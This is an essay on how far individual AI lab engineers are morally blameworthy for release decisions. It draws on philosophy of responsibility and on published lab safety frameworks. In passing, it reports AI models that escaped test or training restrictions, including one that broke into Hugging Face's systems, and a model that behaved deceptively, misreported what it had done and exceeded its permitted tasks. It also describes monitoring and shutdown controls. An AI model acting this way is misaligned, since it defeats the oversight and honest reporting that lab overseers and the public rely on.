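# The moral responsibility of individual AI engineers for release decisions at large labs

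## What it takes to be morally responsible

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A release decision is a lab's choice about who gets a model and with what limits, whether the model goes to the public, a few customers or only the lab's own staff. Hundreds of people may have worked towards that decision. Some trained the model, some tested it, and a handful approved the launch. Others built safeguards, which are measures to limit harm such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send, restricting access or monitoring use. If the model causes harm, the lab and its executives are the obvious ones to blame. Whether an individual engineer also deserves blame, and how much, is a separate question in moral philosophy.

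Suppose a lab releases a model that is good at finding flaws in software. One engineer wrote a filter to block requests for help breaking into computers, but it misses requests phrased as homework, and a criminal uses the model to get into a hospital's network. The hospital cancels operations and a patient dies. These facts do not settle whether it is fair to blame the engineer, because they leave out whether she knew about the weakness, whether she could have held the filter back, and whether the launch would have gone ahead anyway.

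### Senses of "responsible"

Calling the engineer responsible for the death could mean only that her work was among the causes. Causal responsibility is easy to incur, and even a small child can have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. His ignorance counts against blaming him, but he still caused the explosion.

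A lawyer who calls someone responsible usually means that a court could make them pay or punish them. Legal responsibility has its own rules. Product liability law, for example, can hold a company liable for a defective product even when none of its employees behaved badly. Courts also have to divide blame among several parties. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) gives the example of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, for which a US district judge assigned 67% of the blame to BP and the rest to other firms.

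Role responsibility is the set of duties attached to a position. In this sense, the filter was the engineer's responsibility from the day she took the job, before anything had gone wrong. Failing in such a duty is often evidence of fault, but it isn't the same as fault, because an employer can assign a duty that nobody could carry out, and a person can do everything her job asks and still behave badly.

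Moral responsibility concerns praise and blame. A person is blameworthy if they are an appropriate target of moral blame for an act, an omission or its result. Much of the modern discussion goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson pointed out that people react differently to an accidental injury than to the same injury done out of contempt. On his view, people blame someone for showing too little regard for others, and an excuse works by showing that the regard was there after all. Praise has a similar structure but is harder to earn. A minor wrong may deserve some blame, while minimally decent conduct seems to deserve no particular praise.

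Blameworthiness is also distinct from wrongness. Someone who acts wrongly may have an excuse, which removes the blame without making the act right. Philosophers distinguish excuses from exemptions, which cover people of whom nobody can reasonably demand better, such as young children. Engineers at a lab will rarely qualify for an exemption, so almost any defence they offer has to be an excuse. A person may also be blameworthy without having done anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a view, defended by the philosophers Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael Zimmerman, that what matters is whether a person believes she is doing wrong. On this view, an engineer who ships a filter she believes it is wrong to ship would be blameworthy even if the filter worked well.

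### Looking back and looking forward

Moral responsibility includes both blame for past actions and duties about future ones. Before a launch, an engineer has to think about duties, such as what to check and whom to tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a case from Donald Gotterbarn, who writes on the ethics of computing. A programmer had to write code that would raise or lower an X-ray device on a pole to whatever height a technician set. He solved the problem as given but never considered that a patient might be in the way. A technician later set the device to tabletop height without realising that a patient was still underneath, and the device crushed them.

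Gotterbarn complained that computing professionals treat responsibility as a search for the culprit after an accident. He thought this invited excuses, such as that the programmer was one member of a team or that the harm happened far from his desk. He wanted professionals to accept "positive responsibility", an obligation to consider how their work affects other people, whether or not anyone later holds them to account. The X-ray programmer fell short of that obligation. How much blame he deserves for the death is a separate question, which depends on facts such as what he knew about how hospitals would use the device.

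Philosophers also use "forward-looking" in another sense, for theories that justify blame by its good effects on later conduct, as Moritz Schlick's and J. J. C. Smart's did. On such a theory, someone could argue for blaming lab engineers because it would make labs more careful. But in exceptional cases the same reasoning supports blaming people known to be innocent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly everyone who writes on what a responsible person must know holds instead that blame is fitting only as a response to something about the person or what they did. The conditions that follow belong to this second view.

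### Control and awareness

On the usual account, a person is morally responsible for an act when she meets two conditions. The control condition requires that she had adequate control over the act, and also over its outcome if she is to be responsible for that. The epistemic condition requires that she was aware, or should have been aware, of what she was doing and what could result. Most philosophers hold that each condition is necessary and that the two together are sufficient. Some treat the epistemic condition as part of the control condition, arguing that a person who does not know what she is doing is hardly in control of it.

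The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the account with a man called John, who presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing still, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had no good reason to do this, so the act was wrong. Grant that he pressed the button freely. Whether he is blameworthy then depends on what he was aware of, and there are four candidates:

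- **The act itself.** If John took the button for a light switch, or did not know that Mary was on the treadmill, blame seems out of place.
- **Its moral significance.** He may need to believe that pressing the button is wrong. On a weaker version he need only believe that it will hurt Mary, which is what makes it wrong.
- **Its consequences.** He may need to foresee the broken arm, or at least some injury to someone.
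- **An alternative.** He may need to believe that he could have done something permissible instead, such as leaving the button alone.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this is necessary for blame, but most agree that culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance that is the person's own fault, does not fully excuse someone. If John ignored a warning sign above the button, he cannot excuse himself just by saying he thought the button was for the lights.

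The filter engineer's case is like John's, but with a much greater distance between the button and the treadmill. She certainly knows that she is shipping a filter. It is less certain that she knows she is shipping one that lets burglars through, and this second description of her action is the one that matters for blame.

Some philosophers reject the two conditions. Attributionists, such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith, hold that a person is open to blame whenever her conduct reflects her own judgements about what is important, even if she could not have been expected to see that it was wrong. On their view, the engineer's never having thought about hospitals might count against her if it showed how little she cared. Critics reply that this reduces blame to something close to a negative evaluation. Sceptics, by contrast, think that nobody has the kind of free will that deserved blame requires.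 If they are right, the engineer does not deserve blame, but neither does the executive or the criminal, so scepticism does not help to distinguish their cases.

### Splitting control in two

Writers on computing often work with three conditions instead. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there must be a causal connection between the person and the outcome, the person must know of and be able to consider the possible consequences, and she must be free to choose how she acts. The knowledge requirement is the epistemic condition again. The other two come from dividing the control condition into freedom over one's own act and outcome control, the power to affect whether a result comes about. (Causing a result and being able to prevent it are not quite the same, because a person may contribute to something that others would have brought about anyway.)

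In the original treadmill story, one press of the button is both John's free act and the cause of Mary's fall. Two variations separate these. Suppose a stranger grabs John's hand and forces it onto the button. John's finger starts the treadmill, but he didn't choose to press the button. Suppose instead that John presses the button freely, hoping to see Mary fall, but the wire behind it has been cut, and a colleague in the next room starts the treadmill a moment later. John chose to press the button, but his press had no effect on the fall. He can rightly deny that he broke Mary's arm, but he can't deny that he tried to.

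People in large organisations often have control over their own actions but not over the outcome. An engineer may be free to withhold her signature from a test report but unable to stop the launch by doing so. If she signs a report that she knows to be misleading and later pleads that she could not have prevented the release, she has answered the complaint about the release but not the one about her signature. Anyone who treats control as a single thing can easily miss this distinction, and that may include the engineer.

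According to a principle from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, an agent who is responsible for X is also responsible for Y if X causes Y and the relevant epistemic conditions hold. The engineer is responsible for the patient's death only if she is responsible for shipping the filter, shipping it contributed to the death, and she foresaw, or could and should have foreseen, harm of that sort.

One problem with the principle is that it lets luck affect what people are blamed for. Suppose two engineers ship equally careless filters, but a criminal happens to find the flaw in only one of them, and someone dies as a result. Only the engineer who shipped that filter has a death to answer for. The philosopher Andrew Khoury concludes that people are never blameworthy for outcomes, only for the moral quality of what they willed. Most philosophers have not accepted his view. Even if he is right, both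 engineers can still be blamed for any disregard for other people that lay behind their carelessness, so his argument reduces the engineer's responsibility less than it first appears to.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Thompson himself thought the difficulty undermines personal responsibility less than people suppose. A standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and found software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor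 follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame a single person.

The term "responsibility gap" probably comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It refers to cases where it seems someone should answer for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for moral responsibility. Matthias argued that the maker or operator of a machine that learns cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

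A frontier lab has to deal with both the problem of many hands, which would arise even in a firm that built bridges, and the responsibility gap, which would arise even for a lone inventor with a learning machine.

### Blame is not a fixed sum

Blame comes in degrees. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, treats causal contribution as a threshold that a person either crosses or doesn't, and says the degree of responsibility depends on how far the person could have acted otherwise. An engineer whose manager gave her two days to test a filter may deserve some blame for a flaw she missed, but less than if she had been given a month.

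How blameworthy an engineer is depends on what she did, what she knew, what she could have done and how her work contributed to the harm. None of that changes if the chief executive turns out to have behaved worse, because there is no fixed total of blame to divide between them. Legal damages are different. A judge who divides them between companies has to make the shares add up to 100%, so raising one company's share lowers another's. The chief executive's conduct can still affect the engineer's blame indirectly. If he hid test results from her or threatened to dismiss her, he changed what she knew or what she could do, and she may have an excuse on that ground.

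The philosophical essay *Who is responsible* uses an example to show how odd the fixed-sum picture of blame is. A man wants to kill a rival who has fallen into a pit, and recruits a million people to drop in one grain of sand each. If blame shrank in proportion to each person's contribution, none of the million would bear any significant blame, and nobody would count as a murderer even though the rival was murdered. The example depends on helpers who want the man dead, whereas engineers at a lab seldom share a plan to hurt anyone. It therefore supports only the conclusion that sharing a wrong with others does not by itself reduce each person's blame. It doesn't settle how much blame each engineer deserved to begin with.

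Helen Nissenbaum drew a related distinction between liability and accountability. Establishing liability means finding someone to compensate the victims, and once that person is found, no one else has to answer for the harm. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome, so blaming an executive does not by itself clear an engineer.

The same reasoning also protects engineers. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the person nearest the machine, such as a pilot, who is blamed for a failure she had very little control over. After a grave harm, people feel pressure to find someone whose guilt matches it. But if every executive at the lab has a good excuse, that does not make the filter engineer more blameworthy.

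## Who decides on a release, and what each job can change

The engineer who wrote the faulty filter controlled one part of the release. What else she could have changed depends on who handled the model before and after her, and which of those people could have stopped the release. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules about this, but the rules deal with the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and don't cover much of the ordinary work on a release. The risks covered by OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One death in a hospital is far below that threshold. The lab would probably still review the filter, because it also guards against bigger attacks, but a flaw that could only cause small harms might never reach the people who approve launches.

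### From the first training run to the safety review

OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages for a model: research in closed-off environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, so the lab makes at least one release decision before any customer sees the model.

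The research stage begins with pretraining, a long run in which the model learns to predict text from a huge body of examples. Pretraining researchers choose the data and the design, keep the run going, and hand on a model that is good at continuing text but has had little training in how to behave. They can usually halt a run that is failing technically, but executives normally decide whether it should happen at all, because it ties up so much of the lab's computing power. Anthropic has put off pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

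In later training, other researchers teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and carry out long tasks with software tools. Things can go wrong at this stage, well before anyone discusses a launch. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model got past the restrictions that should have kept it offline during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but how quickly someone interprets an alert and gives that order still depends on who is watching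 and whether they have the authority to act.

Evaluators test what the model can do and how it behaves. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, they begin with automated tests that have warning scores set in advance. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews launches. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, to see what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

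If the scores stay below the warning level, the group may conclude that no further action is necessary. If it wants more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. An evaluator can therefore influence the launch decision even though she has no vote on it. If she tests carelessly and gets a low score, the group may not investigate further.

Safeguards engineers build the filters, monitors and access limits. They often start before testing is complete, because OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. A model at the "High" level, which can significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could open up new kinds of routes, also needs them during development. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced OpenAI's first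 Critical rating, for the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

A Safeguards Report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group. It lists the ways a severe harm could happen, the measures against each, how well those measures work, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations in the evidence. If the filter engineer knows that requests phrased as homework get through, that fact belongs in the report. If she leaves it out, the group will overestimate how well the filter works.

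### Recommendation and approval

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend the launch, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger measures or a narrower release. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. It can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

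The board can reverse the leadership's decision and impose a different one. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, leadership briefs the board's Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can demand further reports, but it has to know enough to ask for them, and much of what it knows comes from the executives whose decisions it oversees.

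The *Frontier Governance Framework* has a seemingly firmer rule, under which OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further measures bring the risk down. But somebody has to judge what level is acceptable, and the document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details of who decides on deployment. Under that framework, the leadership accepts any remaining risk. The rule would therefore do much less to constrain an executive who sincerely thought a risk was acceptable than one who admitted it was too high.

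OpenAI's arrangements may change. OpenAI still applied the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* to GPT-6 Astra, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. In that breach, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leads for cyber, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the work is in fact split up, an evaluator who tests for one danger may know less about what her colleagues are finding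 about another.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Internal experts first draft a Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The two officials then judge whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment or further development. They send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors.

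The board and the Trust must themselves approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. This is the argument that a lab's own model adds little danger because other labs' models are dangerous anyway. The policy's governance rules also make the officer responsible for approving relevant launch decisions, but they include no procedure for a disagreement with the chief executive, so it is unclear whether the officer could block a launch alone.

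Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but someone working on a smaller update may see it launch without either document.

Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, so an evaluator's result could in principle oblige the company to stop. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses in February 2026, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors carried on. An evaluator's result is now mostly evidence for the chief executive and the officer to weigh.

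Despite the change, Anthropic still commits to delaying when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The company also remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as an April update made explicit (Anthropic, 2026), but the evaluator cannot make that decision.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval to committees. A model that reached one of the framework's danger thresholds could go on general release only after an appropriate corporate governance body accepted the written case for its safety. Google has since revised the framework.

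No rank-and-file employee has a veto under these rules. At OpenAI, any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, and can raise concerns about breaches of the policy or how the company applies it. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and accepts anonymous reports of breaches. These channels suit an engineer who thinks the lab is breaking its rules, but are less obviously useful to one who thinks the lab is about to do something dangerous that its rules allow.

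Outside assessors might give such an engineer another way to raise concerns. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would work as "embedded assessors" of how it manages risk. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The station also reported OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to others and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement. As it stands, an engineer could not rely on the assessors to hear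 a concern without her employer knowing.

Pressure for outside control has grown since then. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards that would require every lab to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a set level of capability. InfoCom noted that the proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits. Until someone enforces them, each company still makes the final decision about its own releases.

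### After the launch

An engineer with doubts about a launch can ask for less than cancellation. OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes gradual release to wider groups of users, identity checks, and tighter limits for customers it has less reason to trust. The filter engineer could propose, for instance, that vetted security firms get access first to the model's ability to find software flaws while she repairs the filter.

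Once people are using the model, other staff watch for misuse. OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, including every internal use that involves tools. Constantin put the extra computing cost of this monitoring at about 20%. A safeguards engineer can design such a system but can't decide to fund it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the leadership is responsible for finding the resources.

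When something goes wrong after release, the first sign may be an automated alert, a user's complaint, an employee's warning or a call from a journalist. OpenAI has response teams that investigate and, if necessary, contain the problem. Someone on such a team may be able to block an account or tighten a filter on her own authority, which is more than most engineers can do about the launch itself. Withdrawing a whole model is a larger step, but labs do it, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. This only works while the model runs on computers the lab controls, because a lab that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, can't recall the copies.

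### Five jobs

Most of the people in this process do some version of five jobs:

- A **pretraining researcher** works on the data, design or running of the first large training run.
- An **evaluator** tests what a model can do and how it behaves, and reports the results.
- A **safeguards engineer** builds or maintains safeguards, such as the filter in the hospital example.
- A **launch approver** reviews the evidence for a particular release and recommends it or signs it off. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both do this job, with different powers.
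- An **executive** makes the final decision and controls budgets and deadlines. At OpenAI this is the chief executive or a designated deputy.

These jobs overlap in practice, and in a small team one person may both build a safeguard and test it. The published rules determine most of what approvers and executives can do. The powers described below for the other three jobs are inferred from the nature of the work, and a particular lab may give its staff more or less authority.

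| Job | Can start | Can stop | Can delay | Can only report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Experiments and parts of a large run | A run that is failing technically | The run, by asking for time to fix a problem | Worries about how the lab will later use or protect the model |
| Evaluator | Tests | Her own tests | The safety review, by asking for more testing | Dangerous results |
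| Safeguards engineer | Work on a filter or monitor | Her own work on it, until a manager reassigns it | A launch that depends on her part | Flaws she lacks the time or resources to fix |
| Launch approver | Further tests and outside review | At OpenAI, nothing; at Anthropic, possibly a launch | A launch, while further tests run, unless an executive goes ahead | At OpenAI, a finding that the safeguards are insufficient |
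| Executive | Training runs, launches and pauses | Training runs and launches | Training runs and launches | Very little, though the board can overrule a decision |

The power to stop a launch rests mostly with senior executives, but many more employees can delay one. An evaluator can ask for another week, but she can't insist on it if an executive would rather launch without her results. If he does, he has to take responsibility for that decision, and he can't later claim he didn't know her evaluation was unfinished.

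### A release that failed its tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations.

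The model had improved in another respect: it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", giving up before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* recounted that Jain told the Journal it is difficult to keep a model within its limits while also getting it to push through obstacles. The evaluators had found a model that was more persistent but less trustworthy, and someone had to decide whether persistence or trustworthiness mattered more.

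It is not publicly clear who made the decision. Mint credited the safety team with identifying the problems, while Digital Trends attributed the decision to "the company". Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. The *Preparedness Framework* gave the authority to the chief executive or a deputy, but it concerns severe harms in a few areas, and these failures might have come up in a different review. It is also unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group advised against the launch, or whether any executive wanted to go ahead. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but did not say who decided.

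The case shows that a test result can help stop a launch at a frontier lab when the people above the evaluators take it seriously, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do. The decision came about two months after the Hugging Face attack and eight days after the September training run escaped its restrictions, when another misbehaving model would have been especially embarrassing. The same results a year earlier might have led to a launch with a warning attached. The word "scrapped" also overstates what OpenAI gave up, since it kept refining the underlying model.

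If the shelving prevented harm, the evaluators deserve some of the praise. How much praise they deserve depends partly on facts that are not public, such as whether they had to press their findings on reluctant colleagues or filed them as usual.

### A harm that needed no launch

A model can harm outsiders before anyone decides to release it. Digital Trends noted that the Hugging Face attack began in a cybersecurity evaluation. An evaluator testing how well a model can break into computers could cause similar harm by misconfiguring the test so that the model attacks real companies' systems instead of the practice targets.

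The powers in the table look different in a case like this, where the test itself does the damage. An evaluator can only report on a launch, but she can start a test, so the harm can happen without anyone overruling her. A launch approver could make the right decision about whether customers should have the model and still not prevent the harm, because it comes from the testing meant to inform that decision.

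The evaluator may or may not be to blame, because a wrong configuration can come from carelessness, unclear instructions, or a mistake by whoever supplied the test environment. The lab's executives would also bear some responsibility if they had set a schedule that left no time for checks, or had never required a second person to confirm that the test was sealed off. But it is natural to look first at the people who set up the test and those who were supposed to check the setup. These may be quite junior staff whose names don't appear on any launch approval.

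## Whether one engineer's contribution makes a difference

Junior staff who did not sign the launch approval can say that they contributed very little to the release. A reviewer who signed it can say that the launch would have gone ahead without her. These excuses depend on different facts, because a small contribution can decide a close vote, and a large one may change nothing if somebody else was ready to make it.

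### How developers describe their part

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities. The engineers often thought that they lacked the power or skill to answer the questions in responsible AI guidelines, or that answering them was not their responsibility. This is partly because people build AI systems by combining software modules that many others have already worked on. Someone who maintains one module may never learn which products contain it.

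Tricia Griffin, who teaches biomedical and AI ethics, interviewed more than 40 developers for her doctoral thesis. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that companies have an interest in treating developers as "replaceable cogs". She adds that building only a small piece of a system gives developers plausible deniability, which makes it easier to go along with their employers. Many of the developers she interviewed saw the ethical side of what their employers wanted but felt they lacked the tools, or a community of colleagues, to decide well.

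Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, compare what developers said in existing studies with Thompson and Nissenbaum's work on the problem of many hands. They argue that developers are central to the business and science of AI but marginal as moral agents, and that nothing justifies this arrangement. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* (2025), a news summary of the paper, lists four excuses: that a developer is responsible only for the intended use of her system, that she could not have known how others would use it, that her employer compelled her, and that the harm was inevitable.

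That list doesn't explicitly include "my part was tiny" or "someone else would have done it." Inevitability comes closest to the second, since a developer who thinks that progress will bring a certain harm anyway will also think it pointless to refuse. The paper's reply, according to Devdiscourse, is that someone who sees a harm coming has all the more reason to soften it. That is a good answer to a developer who could have added a safeguard. It has less force against one who had no way to soften the harm. Some developers are in that position, and for them the excuse may be correct.

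### Blaming the top, or blaming the company

If no one below the top contributes enough to matter, the blame has to go either to the chief executive or to the lab as a whole. Thompson rejected both options in 1980, arguing that they distort the idea of responsibility.

Superiors have imperfect control over what their subordinates do, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of anonymous student notes on the 1980 paper whose editor does not vouch for them. That is one objection to blaming whoever ranks highest, though doing so is simple. Another is that it can end an inquiry too soon. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences, and so cuts short the search for anyone else at fault.

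Blaming only the organisation avoids accusing the wrong person, and the organisation is best placed to pay compensation and change its practices. Thompson does not object to penalising organisations as well as individuals, but he argues that if only the organisation answers for a failure, its members are either all equally blameworthy or all excused. An evaluator who spent a month warning about a model would be judged the same as the manager who ignored her. Griffin cites the Dutch child benefit scandal, which brought down a government, as a case where individual responsibility was overlooked. An algorithm had treated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. Somebody had set its parameters, but she says the public discussion never included the developers.

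Thompson prefers to ask about individuals. He uses the familiar criteria of causation, freedom and knowledge, and he thinks they work even in large organisations if investigators describe the outcome narrowly enough. Investigators may be unable to name anyone as the cause of a massive oil spill, but still be able to name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the hospital case, a list of everyone who helped cause the patient's death would be very long and not very useful, but there might be only two or three people who let the filter go out without testing it on homework requests.

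The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and wrote instead of a "failure of imagination" and of information that "was not shared". Thompson objects that nobody could tell from such an account which jobs needed redesigning. Investigators need to know who did what even if they don't intend to punish anyone. OpenAI's public account of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra release also doesn't say who made the decision, although the decision was probably a good one.

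Thompson admits that this approach has a limit. Even after an investigator has blamed everyone for exactly what they did, the harm may far exceed the sum of the individual faults. He proposes that an organisation should name particular people to watch over its structure, so that if they neglect this duty, everyone will know whom to blame next time. That may prevent the next disaster, but it leaves no one responsible for part of the last one. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) makes the related claim that the responsibility gap in AI reduces to the problem of many hands unless we accept that a collective can be responsible in its own right.

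### Five approvals

According to the student notes, Thompson never explains what it takes for one person's action to be a cause. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) use game theory to try to explain this. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she chose her action autonomously, the action was a causal factor in the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Their standard for autonomy is low enough that someone who gives in to a threat still meets it. If she has an excuse, it is that she had no reasonable alternative.

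They use the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test for causation. An act causes a result if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the result but would not be sufficient without the act. In their example, a jogger is trapped under a tree trunk that takes two people to lift, and three walkers lift it together. The rescue didn't need any particular walker, but each belongs to a pair that was enough to lift the trunk and would not have been enough without her. So each walker helped to cause the rescue.

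A launch review can have the same structure. Suppose that five reviewers vote on releasing the model with the weak filter, and that three objections would stop it. All five approve. Any one of them can truthfully say that if she had objected, four approvals would have remained and the model would still have gone out. But take her approval together with any two others. Those three guarantee the release whatever the remaining pair do, because two objections are not enough to stop it. Without her approval, the other two guarantee nothing. Her approval is therefore a cause of the release, and so is everyone else's. (Each reviewer belongs to six of the ten possible groups of three.)

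A reviewer's vote against a release would not have helped to cause it. Braham and van Hees warn, however, that whether she was a cause depends on how much of the sequence of events one considers. A committee member who voted against a decision may have helped to cause it by agreeing to join the committee, if there would otherwise have been no vote. Similarly, a safeguards engineer could vote against a launch that her own earlier work had made possible.

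How likely was it that one objection would have decided the matter? Hers decides only if exactly two of the other four object. If each of them objects independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is

6 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

where 6 is the number of ways of choosing two people out of four. With *p* at 0.3, the result is 6 × 0.3² × 0.7², or about 0.26. With *p* at 0.05 it is about 0.014. The same figures are the amounts by which her approval raises the chance of release:

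| Chance that each colleague objects | Chance of release if she approves | Chance of release if she objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 91.6% | 65.2% | 26.5 points |
| 5% | 99.95% | 98.6% | 1.35 points |

The difference is a good guide to how much an objection can be expected to achieve. Even the smaller figure may be reason enough to object. If a bad release would injure a thousand people, an objection with a 1.35% chance of stopping it would prevent 13 or 14 injuries on average, and the engineer might face nothing worse than an awkward meeting.

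This figure is a poor guide to whether she was a cause, since all five approvals pass the NESS test in both rows. It is also a poor measure of her blame. If blame followed this figure, a reviewer would be less to blame when her colleagues approve everything, and a lab could reduce everyone's blame by appointing more such colleagues. The figure also doesn't show whether approving was wrong, since a reviewer who read the evidence carefully and reasonably judged the filter adequate has a defence at either value of *p*.

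The calculation also assumes that the reviewers decide independently, which they probably don't. They read the same report and may all miss the same flaw. If the other four always voted as a block, her objection could never be the deciding one. But explaining an objection before the vote can change minds. Suppose her colleagues each have a 5% chance of objecting if she says nothing, but a 30% chance if she explains the homework problem in the meeting. Speaking up and objecting then gives a 35% chance of stopping the release, compared with about 0.05% if she silently approves. Her influence is roughly 25 times what the formula gives at 5%, and nearly all of it comes from speaking before the vote. A reviewer who argues afterwards that her one vote could not have mattered may be right, but she might still have changed the outcome by speaking in the meeting.

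### When the others were certain to approve

Now suppose she knew that the other four would approve whatever she said. Braham and van Hees discuss two snipers who shoot a victim at the same moment. One would have fired in any case, so the other could not have saved the victim by holding back. Braham and van Hees still think the second sniper is responsible, even though he lacked outcome control, because he could have avoided being one of the causes.

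They call this the "avoidance potential" of an action. It is the number of cases, among the things other people could realistically have been expected to do, in which the person taking that action would not have been a cause of the outcome. Someone who caused an outcome is responsible for it if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential. For the reviewer with four determined colleagues, there is only one case to count. Objecting scores one, because the release would then happen through the others' approvals, while approving scores zero because it would make her a cause. If she approves, she is therefore responsible for the release, even though she could not have prevented it.

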